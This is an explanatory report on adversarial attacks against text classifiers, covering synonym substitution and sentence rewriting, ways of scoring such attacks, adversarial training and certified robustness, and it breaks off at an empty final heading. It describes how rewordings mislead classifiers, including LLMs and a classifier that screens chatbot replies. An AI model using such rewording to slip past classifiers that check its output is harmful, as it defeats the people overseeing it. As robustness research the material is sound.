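# Sentence rewriting and synonym substitution as attacks on text classifiers, and what training against each protects

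## How a change of wording makes a text classifier err

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Researchers have repeatedly found that rewording a text can change its label even when the meaning stays the same. In synonym substitution, an attacker replaces single words with similar ones and keeps the sentence structure. In sentence rewriting, the attacker may change any of the words and their order, as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. Most of the founding experiments on both attacks were done between 2018 and 2024 on small classifiers, often built on BERT, a language model released in 2018.

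Classifiers sort email into spam and non-spam, news stories by topic, and reviews by sentiment (favourable or unfavourable). Others look for hate speech or misinformation, where errors do more harm. A newer use is checking chatbot replies. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, gives the example of a bank that runs each reply through a classifier before the customer sees it, to block anything resembling financial advice.

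A text classifier converts a text into numbers, uses them to compute a probability for each label, and picks the most probable label. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a very small classifier for film reviews. It computes six numbers from a review, including how many words appear on a list of positive words (such as "great", "nice" and "enjoyable") and how many appear on a list of negative ones. Each number is multiplied by a weight learned in training, which is 2.5 for the positive word count and −5.0 for the negative word count. For one grudgingly favourable review, the weighted sum is 0.833. A standard function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 converts this sum into a probability of 0.70 for "positive", which leaves 0.30 for "negative".

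Suppose "superb" replaces "great" in that review, and the list of positive words lacks "superb". The count of positive words falls from three to two, the sum drops by 2.5 to −1.667, and the probability of "positive" falls to 0.16. The classifier now labels the review "negative", though it is as favourable as before. Modern classifiers have no hand-made lists and compute far more than six numbers, but a change of wording can make them err in much the same way.

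### One headline, three wordings

*Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni, 2020) gives an example from AG News, a collection of news items labeled World, Sports, Business, or Science/Technology. The sentence "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" has the label World. When the paper's program rewrote it as "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", a BERT classifier labeled it Business.

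The table sets a synonym-swapped version between the two. That middle sentence is invented, and so are all the probabilities.

| Sentence | World | Business | Science/Technology | Sports | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey is put on track for EU membership | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.02 | World |
| Turkey is put on course for EU affiliation | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Business |
| EU puts Turkey on track for full membership | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Business |

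In the middle row, each new word replaces one with roughly the same meaning in the same position. The rewrite also differs from the original in only four of its eight positions, but none of its replacements are synonyms: "EU" for "Turkey", "puts" for "is", "Turkey" for "put" and "full" for "EU". The meaning survives because the sentence has changed from passive to active. A strict reader could object that the rewrite specifies that the EU does the putting and adds "full", but the story still belongs under World.

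*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reports a classifier's actual probabilities for a film review before and after an attack. The classifier, a small neural network that was right on 90% of test reviews, labelled the original "negative" with 78.0% confidence. The review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The altered review was still clearly negative to a human reader, but the classifier labelled it "positive" with 59.8% confidence.

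### Why text has no invisible changes

An adversarial text example is a text that somebody has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. The idea comes from work on images, where an attacker shifts many pixels by tiny amounts and the picture looks the same to a person. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) writes the conditions for an altered picture x′ as f(x′) = y′ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where f is the classifier, x the original picture, y′ the wrong label that the attacker wants, and ε a limit on the distance between the two pictures. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so ε can be small enough that no viewer notices the change, which makes it clear that the correct label is still the same.

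Text is made of whole words, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, identifies two consequences. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and an attacker cannot search for the nearest misclassified sentence in the usual way, which follows gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input shifts by tiny amounts). Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), mentions a workaround, which is to convert the text to continuous numbers and then use a method from image research. Alzantot and colleagues had already objected that this does not solve the problem, because readers can perceive every change to a text, and a sentence in which every word is replaced by a close neighbour will look odd.

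Because readers can see a change of wording, researchers list conditions that the altered text must meet. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorts these into four groups: the meaning stays the same, no new grammatical errors appear, the two texts stay close as strings of characters, and nothing looks suspicious to a reader. The last is separate from the others. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives the example of a synonym from Shakespeare's English, which might preserve the meaning and grammar of a modern academic paper but still look suspicious. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, use a different list, asking that people still give the text its old label, that it mean the same as the original, and that it read naturally.

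A threat model specifies which altered sentences an attacker may use and what the attacker can see of the classifier. If it permits only swaps between similar words, the Turkey rewrite is not allowed, because "EU" is not a synonym of "Turkey". If it requires only that the sentence as a whole keep its meaning, the rewrite is allowed, but researchers then need a way to measure how closely two sentences match in meaning.

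### Why the answer moves at all

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on thousands of example texts. It doesn't check why a word goes with a label. In the film-review classifier of *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), four of the words that counted strongly towards "positive" were "enjoyable", "masterpiece", "animated" and "spielberg". The first two express an opinion. The other two presumably counted because the animated films and Spielberg films in the training data had mostly good reviews. That association helps on similar data but has nothing to do with whether a particular reviewer liked a film. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), Chew, Lin and colleagues found that such correlations also make unrelated words cluster together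 in the classifier's numerical representations of words.

Changing a single word can be enough to make a classifier err. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that a classifier repeatedly mistook business news for technology news when "online" was inserted. They then tested each of the roughly 30,000 entries in a BERT classifier's vocabulary on training sentences that the classifier labelled correctly. They substituted the entry for each word of a sentence in turn, and counted the sentence as flipped if any of these substitutions changed the label. For news items, this took 197 hours on a graphics processor. Ninety-five percent of the vocabulary could flip at least 6.5% of the news items and at least 12.4% of film reviews. The most powerful 0.1%, about thirty words, could flip as much as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

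Those figures overstate the danger in one respect, because they include replacements that garble the sentence or change its meaning. A review in which "awful" has replaced "great" should get a different label, so only some of the flips are adversarial examples. The figures do show how much one word can change the classifier's output, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Large language models prompted to classify text have this weakness too, at least those of the 2024 generation. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports natural-looking rewordings that misled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in tests on four sensitive classification tasks, and that also worked on models the attack had never queried. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes synonym substitution beyond classifiers, against ranking models, which order search results.

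### What an attacker works with

Many of the attacks assume only black-box access. As Alzantot and colleagues define it, the attacker does not know the classifier's design, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and read the predictions with their confidence scores. Under white-box access, the attacker knows the design and can compute gradients. Confidence scores help a black-box attacker find useful swaps even when the predicted label does not change. Suppose that changing "track" to "course" lowers the probability of World from 0.64 to 0.57. The classifier still predicts World, but the attacker has learned that the swap helps and can keep it while trying the next. If the classifier returned only the label, the attacker could not see this progress.

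To find candidate words, attackers often turn to word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, in effect a point in a space with many dimensions, and a program computes it from the company that the word keeps in a large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with raw counts from Wikipedia:

| | near "computer" | near "data" | near "pie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 |
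| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 |
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two such rows of counts. It is 1 when the rows point in the same direction and, for counts like these, 0 when they share no contexts. The cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" but only 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". To find a substitute for a word, an attacker looks up the words whose rows have the highest cosine with its own.

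Closeness of this kind is a rough guide to meaning, because opposites also appear in similar contexts. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), a university lecture, gives the example of "hot" and "cold", which both fit the gap in "The water was ___". Alzantot and colleagues therefore used embeddings that had been further processed, with the aim of leaving only synonyms among a word's neighbours. Even synonyms are imperfect substitutes, because probably no two words mean exactly the same thing. Jurafsky and Martin note that "H2O" and "water" name the same substance, but "H2O" would be out of place in a hiking guide.

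A masked language model is another source of substitute words. It predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, whereas a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 uses only the preceding words. BERT is the best-known example. According to Jurafsky and Martin, its developers trained it on about 3.3 billion words of text by selecting 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), blanking most of these, and adjusting the model until it predicted the originals well. BERT has about 100 million parameters, which is small by present standards.

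Research on these attacks uses BERT both as a target and as a source of substitute words. BERT becomes a classifier when a small classifying layer is added and the whole model is trained on labelled texts. Without that change, it is a masked language model, which predicts missing words from the text around them, and an attacker can use its predictions as substitutes. Given "EU puts Turkey on track for ___ membership", it may well rate "full" as likely. It may also rate "NATO" as likely, which would make it a different news story. An attack that uses these predictions therefore needs a separate check on meaning.

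### Training on altered texts

The standard defence, adversarial training, also came from image research. Developers train the classifier on altered texts that keep their original labels. They would, for instance, add the Turkey rewrite to the training data with the label World. They hope that, with enough such examples, the classifier will stop relying on the associations that the attack exploited.

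In an early trial, Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered film reviews to the 25,000 in their training set and trained a new classifier from scratch. It classified nearly all of those 1,000 correctly, but on fresh reviews it was no harder to attack than the old classifier. However, the altered reviews made up only about 4% of the enlarged set, and all of them came from an attack on the old classifier.

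Xu and colleagues, in their 2024 work on single-word changes, used altered sentences much more heavily, making new ones at every step of training. They measured the success rate of their own one-word attack, which is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack found a permitted change that made the classifier err. On news items, the training lowered this rate from 82.7% to 33.7% without reducing accuracy on ordinary items. On film reviews, the rate fell less, from 93.5% to 61.8%. The training also gave some protection against three older attacks that may change several words, lowering their success in 20 of 24 comparisons.

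All of those attacks alter a sentence word by word. It is unclear whether training against word swaps also protects a classifier against rewrites. Both kinds of attack may exploit the same bad association, such as one between the word "full" and the label Business, and training that weakens the association would then hinder both. But training only on swaps uses sentences that keep their original structure, so a classifier may learn to treat "course" like "track" without being trained on any sentence whose subject has become its object.

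## Measuring success, similarity, fluency and label preservation

Researchers score an attack by how often the classifier errs, how close the altered texts stay to the originals in meaning, how naturally they read, and whether their original correct labels still apply. Only human readers can determine whether a label still applies. Programs usually compute the other three measures, and the choice of program and cut-off can move a reported success rate from above 80% to below 20%.

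### Successes and queries

The attack success rate leaves out texts that the classifier already got wrong:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ texts classified correctly before the attack

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly, and an attack finds misclassified versions of 600 of those 900. The success rate is 600/900, or 66.7%. The after-attack accuracy, measured with the 600 altered texts in place of their originals, is 300/1,000, or 30%. After-attack accuracy equals the original accuracy multiplied by (1 − success rate), so a reader who knows the original accuracy can calculate either figure from the other.

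The denominator of the success rate varies between papers. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) divides by all the texts that the attacker altered. If the attack above had found no permitted change for 100 of the 900 texts, its success rate by that definition would be 600/800, or 75%.

A third measure is the number of queries, or how many times the attack submits a text to the classifier. Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, a synonym-substitution attack that replaces a text's most influential words until the label changes. Against BERT, it needed an average of 357 queries for a news item of about 43 words and 4,403 for an article of about 885. A search that makes more queries can succeed more often. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* compares TextFooler's search with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot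 and colleagues, which combines the best earlier candidates to make new ones. Under the same constraints on the altered text, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%, but the genetic algorithm used 3,226 queries per review and TextFooler's search used 77. Some recent work therefore sets a query limit before comparing attacks. *LBA* (2026), for example, compares attacks that may make only a few queries.

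### Closeness in wording and in meaning

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counted in words, the synonym-swapped Turkey headline is two edits from the original and the rewrite is four. The measure is exact and quick to compute, but it ignores meaning, so changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" counts as one edit, the same as changing it to "summer's afternoon". *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording test inputs, reports edit distance alongside a verdict on whether the two texts mean the same, because a verdict that they do is weak evidence if the program has hardly changed anything.

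To compare meanings, most of the attack papers use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers. The usual choice is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), released in 2018. The similarity score is again the cosine, here of the two sentences' lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers per sentence, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product u · v is 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If v were (5, 0), the cosine would be 15/25 = 0.60.

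A cross-encoder reads both sentences together and returns a similarity score, without making a separate list of numbers for each. Xu and Veeramachaneni (2021), in *Attacking Text Classifiers via Sentence Rewriting Sampler*, used one built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and trained on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The model has to run again for every pair, so searching through candidates with it is slow.

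Similarity scores from different encoders are not on a common scale. *Focus On Facts* (2026) reports that the average cosine between a sentence and one it entails is 0.52 under an ordinary embedding model and 0.89 after further training meant to make the model sensitive to facts rather than style. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore reject the average pair under the original model and accept it under the retrained one. A fixed cut-off is also more lenient towards long texts because, as Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, a single swap changes the score less in a long text than in a short one.

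### Fluency as predictability

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of l words x₁ … x_l,

perplexity = exp( −(1/l) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. Suppose the four words of a short sentence have probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0001, its fourth root is 0.1, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 10. If an attack replaces the last word with a rarer one of probability 0.0125, the perplexity rises to 20. The perplexity ratio, altered over original, is 2.

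Xu and Veeramachaneni's printed formula for perplexity omits the exponential, so it gives the logarithm of perplexity. Anyone who uses it to recompute their ratios will get different values. For example, perplexities of 100 and 20 have a ratio of 5, but their logarithms have a ratio of about 1.5.

Dividing by the original's perplexity also guards against unfair comparisons between attacks that succeed on different texts. A 2022 revision of the same paper found that, on a hate-speech dataset, TextFooler's altered texts had lower perplexity than those from the paper's own attack. This was because the original posts on which TextFooler succeeded were easier to predict, with an average log perplexity of 3.24, compared with 3.94 for those on which the other attack succeeded.

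### One attack at 86%, 65% and 17%

Xu and Veeramachaneni report that TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News from 92.2% to 12.5%. The success rate is (92.2 − 12.5)/92.2, or about 86%. In their work on single-word changes, Xu and colleagues give a success rate of 65.2% for the same attack, dataset and type of classifier. The 2022 revision gives 16.8%.

The most visible difference between the papers is how similar the altered text must be to the original. The 86% figure counts every misclassified text that passed TextFooler's own checks. For the 65.2% figure, the USE cosine between the two texts must also be above 0.8, and for the 16.8% figure the cut-off is 0.95.

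TextFooler's similarity checks are weaker than they sound. According to the source code of TextAttack, a library that reimplements published attacks, the released TextFooler program accepts replacement words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, although the paper states 0.7. The program also allows an angle of up to 0.5 radians between two sentence embeddings, which is a cosine of about 0.88, but it compares each new version with the version before the latest swap instead of the original. Two swaps at the limit could therefore leave an angle of 1 radian from the original, a cosine of only 0.54. This drift probably explains why Jin and colleagues, whose attack replaced 22% of the words in each news item, measured an average similarity of just 0.57 between altered and original items. TextAttack's version of the check compares a window of 15 words and skips shorter texts.

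Differences between the classifiers may also contribute. The one behind the 65.2% figure had an accuracy of 93.7% before the attack, compared with 92.2% for the other, although both papers trained for 20,000 batches of 32 texts. This is unlikely to explain much, because Jin and colleagues used another BERT classifier and their own software and also found a success rate of nearly 87%, with accuracy falling from 94.2% to 12.5%.

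The timing of the check could matter more. TextFooler stops once it has a misclassified text. The stricter papers appear to have applied their cut-offs to finished texts. If so, a text that scored 0.94 counted as a failure even if a longer search would have found one at 0.96, and the 16.8% figure understates how many news items have a misclassified near-synonym version above the cut-off.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* offers a cleaner test because it changes the conditions inside the search and keeps the datasets and search method fixed. To choose the cut-offs, the researchers asked crowd workers whether changes preserved meaning. On average, workers agreed that they did once the cosine similarity reached 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, with the sentences encoded by a BERT-based model instead of USE. The stricter attack also ran a grammar checker.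 The table gives this attack's success rates in percent, and the rates after the researchers removed one cut-off at a time.

| Texts | TextFooler as published | Stricter version | Stricter, no sentence cut-off | Stricter, no word cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 87.1 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 22.9 | 74.6 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

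Most of the fall comes from the rule on individual words. Removing the grammar checker added only about one percentage point or less. The experiment also found that the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues was stronger than TextFooler under equal conditions. TextFooler had looked stronger before, but its published conditions were looser (a minimum word cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the genetic attack).

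### When an attack optimises its own score

Xu and Veeramachaneni built a sentence-rewriting attack that proposes changes and tends to keep those that improve a combined score. The score penalises a rewritten sentence if its perplexity is above the original's, if its similarity to the original is below a target, or if it fails to fool the classifier. One variant measured similarity with USE and another with the cross-encoder, and the results were evaluated with the same two models. Each variant scored better on the measure it had optimised.

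Evaluating an attack with the same similarity model it optimised is circular. Any similarity model makes some mistakes, and an attack that tries many sentences and keeps the high scorers will keep some that the model misjudged along with the real paraphrases. A high score therefore shows that the search worked, but it is poor evidence that the meaning survived. GPT-2's perplexity is likewise poor evidence of fluency, because the attack optimised that too. A score from a model that the attack never used is better evidence, though two models may make the same mistakes.

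Morris tested whether similarity models could be fooled. His program replaced at least three words per text with their antonyms and searched for results that the models still scored as similar to the original. In one film review, it replaced "please", "love" and "young" with "displease", "hate" and "old". Morris calls such texts second-order adversarial examples. The similarity model is wrong about them, and the classifier may be right to change its answer.

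He then compared USE with BERTScore, which matches two texts word by word using BERT's representations. For each measure, he plotted the successes of a synonym attack against those of the antonym attack as the cut-off varied, and computed the area under the curve, scaled so that 0 means the measure is useless. USE scored higher in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. With BERT as the classifier, the gap was wide on pairs of image captions (0.730 against 0.590) and negligible on film reviews (0.383 against 0.382). At any cut-off, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, so Morris inferred that most published adversarial examples are probably genuine errors by the classifier. But he counted a synonym swap as genuine if it cleared the cut-off, and no reader checked it.

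### Automatic scores against human annotations

Xu and Veeramachaneni compared the automatic measures with two sets of human annotations, one of 4,200 and one of 3,600. The perplexity ratio correlated with human judgments of sentence quality, and the USE and cross-encoder similarity scores both correlated with human ratings of similarity. Neither similarity score reliably correlated with label match, the share of altered texts to which readers still give the original label. The relationship varied by dataset, and on AG News higher similarity went with worse label preservation.

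That is a problem for similarity cut-offs, which are meant to ensure that the original label still applies. One likely reason is that a similarity score covers the whole sentence, while the label may depend on a word or two. The 2022 revision accepted only altered texts with a USE score above 0.95, but its human raters still gave TextFooler's texts an average label match of 0.90 on AG News and 0.46 on hate speech (1 meant that the original label still fitted, 0.5 that the rater was unsure).

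Readers sometimes disagree with a dataset's labels even when the text is unaltered. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), they gave the official label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts, so the fair comparison for the altered texts is 89%, not 100%. The result also depends on which altered texts are counted. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* separates attempts that fooled the classifier from attempts that failed. When people made the word swaps, 90% of the failed attempts kept the original sentiment, but only 58% of the successful ones did. For a genetic algorithm, the figures were 98% and 86%. Changing the real sentiment is an easy way to change a classifier's answer, so an average over all attempts overstates how often the successful ones preserve the label.

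Similarity ratings depend on the question judges are asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* warns that people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. Judges in that study instead rated, on a five-point scale, whether the changes preserved the meaning. Even then, only about half of the judges chose the most common answer for a given pair.

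### Mutual implication

A stricter test of similarity uses entailment, a concept from logic. One sentence entails another if anybody who accepts the first must accept the second. In *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, Nighojkar and Licato (2021) treat two sentences as paraphrases only if each entails the other, which they call mutual implication. They check for this with a model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

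A mutual implication test catches differences that similarity scores miss. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, note that BERTScore rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as highly similar. The sentences have the same structure and similar wording, and they name related products. But neither sentence implies the other, so the pair fails the test.

A test of whether two sentences imply each other also accepts paraphrases that a similarity score would reject. Nighojkar and Licato paid people to rewrite sentences so that the meaning stayed the same but the BLEURT score was as low as possible. BLEURT is a trained similarity score that usually runs from about −2.2 to 1.1. In 5,007 attempts, people produced 2,659 pairs that scored 0.5 or less on BLEURT and that the inference model classified as implying each other. This is the more useful property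 for sentence rewriting, since a good rewrite may share few words with its original.

Where Nighojkar and Licato's test gives a yes or a no, Kassem and Saad use a graded version:

MI(A, B) = [ L(A ⇒ B) + L(B ⇒ A) ] / 2

L is the inference model's score for entailment in the given direction. For example, if A is the Turkey headline and B is its rewrite, invented scores of 0.95 for B implying A and 0.60 for A implying B give an MI of 0.775. The second score is lower because only the rewrite describes the membership as "full".

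Averaging the two entailment scores makes the test less strict. In an example from *Focus On Facts*, "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", but the reverse doesn't hold because the shorter sentence omits the shirt. Ideal scores of 1 and 0 would average 0.5. Kassem and Saad discard rewrites that score below 0.5, so this one would just pass. Using the lower of the two scores would reject it. They also reward their paraphrasing model for a high MI during training and then filter its output with MI, so the evaluation is circular again, although MI is a better measure.

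In *D-Judge* (2026), two-way entailment matched human judgement better than embedding similarity did. People judged whether each of 100 rewritten chatbot replies gave as much actionable information as the original, and they said yes for 90% of the rewrites that the entailment model accepted. But entailment models are themselves sensitive to wording. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes models that change their answer about a pair of sentences when one sentence is reworded, even though they had judged the two wordings to entail each other.

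Recent work tends to combine measures. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) accepts a rewrite only if entailment in both directions and a similarity score support it, and otherwise keeps the original sentence. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) requires a rewrite to meet cut-offs of 0.61 and 0.77 on two embedding-based scores and to pass checks by two large language models, one for meaning and one for fluency.

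Language models can judge fairly well whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a Gemini model judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to their originals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. A model may still be too lenient towards text that a related model wrote, a bias that *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting* acknowledges and tries to offset with its embedding scores.

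## What can be proved about the sentences each attack may reach

An attack success rate reflects only the altered texts that one attack tried, whereas a proof can cover every permitted text if the threat model defines the permitted texts precisely. A classifier is certified on a text when a calculation shows that no permitted change to the text alters the classifier's answer. Certificates for synonym substitution date from 2019. Later ones cover small numbers of insertions, deletions and other edits, but none of the certificates described here covers free paraphrase.

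### Two sets of permitted sentences

In their 2020 paper on sentence rewriting, Xu and colleagues write both kinds of threat model as sets. For a sentence x with the words x₁ … x_l, the k-word substitution set is

Δₖ(x) = { u : uᵢ ≠ xᵢ in at most k positions, and cos(E(xᵢ), E(uᵢ)) ≥ ε in every position }

where E gives a word's embedding. An attacker may change up to k words, and each new word must be similar to the one it replaces. The sentence-level set is

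Δ(x) = { u : ppl(u) ≤ λ · ppl(x), and cos(R(u), R(x)) ≥ ε }

where ppl is perplexity under GPT-2 and R(u) is the sum of the embeddings of the words in u, leaving out stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "is"). The new sentence may be at most λ times as hard to predict as the original, and its summed embedding must point in nearly the same direction. The paper uses a strict setting (λ = 2, ε = 0.95) and a looser one (λ = 5, ε = 0.90).

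If each word of a 20-word sentence has eight acceptable substitutes, there are nine options at every position, and the substitution set contains 9²⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁹) sentences when k is unlimited. Even with k = 4, it contains about 20 million. But if the original is in the passive voice, the set doesn't contain its active version. Every variant has 20 words, and each word is either the original word in that position or one of its eight substitutes. Changing the voice moves the subject and object to new positions and often changes the number of words.

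On the same assumption, the eight-word Turkey headline has 9⁸, or about 43 million, variants, but its active-voice rewrite is not among them. A guarantee over the substitution set therefore does not cover most rewrites. A guarantee over the sentence-level set would not cover all word swaps either, because a rare synonym can raise the perplexity above the limit.

### Bounding every swap at once

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers with guarantees against synonym substitution. They let the attacker change every word, choosing from at most eight neighbours in the synonym-oriented embeddings that Alzantot and colleagues had used. They fixed these options in advance, based on the original sentence, so that an attacker could not drift from its meaning by replacing a replacement.

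Film reviews from the IMDB dataset had a median of 10³¹ permitted variants, far too many to check one by one. Just 32 words with eight substitutes each would give about that many. Since the reviews can run to hundreds of words, most words must have had few substitutes or none.

Giving every word the same embedding as its substitutes would stop any swap from affecting the classifier, but it would also make words with opposite meanings indistinguishable, because each substitute has substitutes of its own. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up sharing one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

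They used interval bound propagation instead, a method from image research that computes a range for each number inside the classifier. An invented classifier for two-word reviews shows how it works. It represents each word by two numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 2 |
| superb (substitute for "great") | 2 | 1 |
| fine (substitute for "great") | 1 | 1 |
| film | 1 | 0 |
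| movie (substitute for "film") | 1 | 1 |

The classifier adds up the first numbers to get s₁ and the second numbers to get s₂. It then computes h = max(0, 2s₁ − s₂) and answers "positive" if h − 0.5 is above zero. For "great film", s₁ = 4, s₂ = 2 and the final score is 5.5. The bounds for all six permitted reviews come from four steps:

1. Find the range of each number over a word and its substitutes. For "great" the ranges are 1 to 3 and 1 to 2. For "film" they are 1 to 1 and 0 to 1.
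2. Add the ranges. This puts s₁ between 2 and 4, and s₂ between 1 and 3.
3. Apply the weights. Since s₂ has a negative weight, 2s₁ − s₂ is lowest when s₁ is lowest and s₂ is highest, which gives 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. The highest value is 2 × 4 − 1 = 7.
4. Apply the remaining operations to both ends of the range. Here max(0, ·) changes nothing, and subtracting 0.5 puts the final score between 0.5 and 6.5.

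The whole range is above zero, so the classifier labels all six reviews positive. The same calculation would work with 10³¹ variants, because the amount of computation does not depend on the number of combinations.

The bounds are looser than they need to be. The lowest actual score among the six reviews is 1.5, for "fine movie". The calculation gave 0.5 because it allowed for a nonexistent word with the first number of "fine" and the second number of "great". A certificate can therefore fail even when no attack exists. If the classifier subtracted 1.5 instead of 0.5, the lower bound would be −0.5 and the certificate would fail, even though "fine movie" would still score 0.5.

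In a real network the looseness can grow from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers to keep the bounds tight, by minimising

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the worst-case loss

where the loss measures how wrong the classifier is and κ sets the weight of the guarantee. They began with narrow ranges and widened them during training. The network also learned to transform the word embeddings before the ranges were computed, and without this step no convolutional network (one that slides a small window along the text) exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

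The table gives the results for that type of network on IMDB, in percent. The attack is the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews that the classifier provably gets right under every permitted combination of swaps.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With randomly altered copies | 35.2 | 0.3 |
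| On the bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The accuracy against the worst permitted swaps lies between the two columns, which differ by less than one percentage point for the network trained on the bounds. The network trained on altered copies was trained on four random variants of each review, out of a median of 10³¹. Training on altered copies worked much better on a natural language inference dataset with far shorter texts. Accuracy under attack there was 71%, compared with 75% for training on the bounds and 41% for ordinary training.

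With the guarantee, accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Checking certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

One of the certified classifiers averages the embeddings of all the words in a review, so word order does not affect its answer. Its certified accuracy of 68.9% therefore also holds for every reordering of the permitted variants. This kind of certificate would still not cover the Turkey rewrite, which swaps "Turkey" and "EU" but also replaces "is" and "put" with "full" and "puts", because "full" is not a synonym of "is".

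### What the sentence-level set lets in

The sentence-level set probably includes the Turkey rewrite. Without stopwords, the two headlines differ only in "put" versus "puts" and the added "full", so their summed embeddings should be close.

But a sum ignores word order. For both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", R is E(dog) + E(bit) + E(man), so their cosine is 1 and no value of ε can prevent one from being rewritten as the other. Only the perplexity limit could, but for any λ of 1 or more it permits at least the rewrite from the sentence with higher perplexity to the one with lower perplexity.

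Leaving out stopwords can also hide a negation. Many standard stopword lists include "not", and with such a list "the film is not good" has the same sum as "the film is good".

Xu and colleagues print adversarial examples with similar slips. One rewrite turns a 34-to-31 football victory into a "21-to-22" victory. Another turns the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive into a software maker, and the classifier changes its answer from Business to Science/Technology, which is arguably correct for the new text. In a third, a complaint that a film's ideas "won't fly with most intelligent viewers" becomes a sentence about "this rather intelligent movie", and the answer changes from negative to positive.

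How much this matters depends on the task. A news story usually keeps its topic when two names are swapped or a score is wrong. In natural language inference, which the paper also tests, who did what to whom can decide the label. When it does, a classifier that gives every sentence in the sentence-level set the same answer must get some of them wrong.

Interval bound propagation is also hard to apply to the sentence-level set. The method starts from a short list of options for each position, whereas this set limits only the sentence as a whole. Xu and colleagues rejected a threat model based on the Universal Sentence Encoder because a neural network makes the set hard to analyse, but their own perplexity condition has the same problem because it relies on GPT-2, which is also a neural network.

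### A guarantee for the attacker

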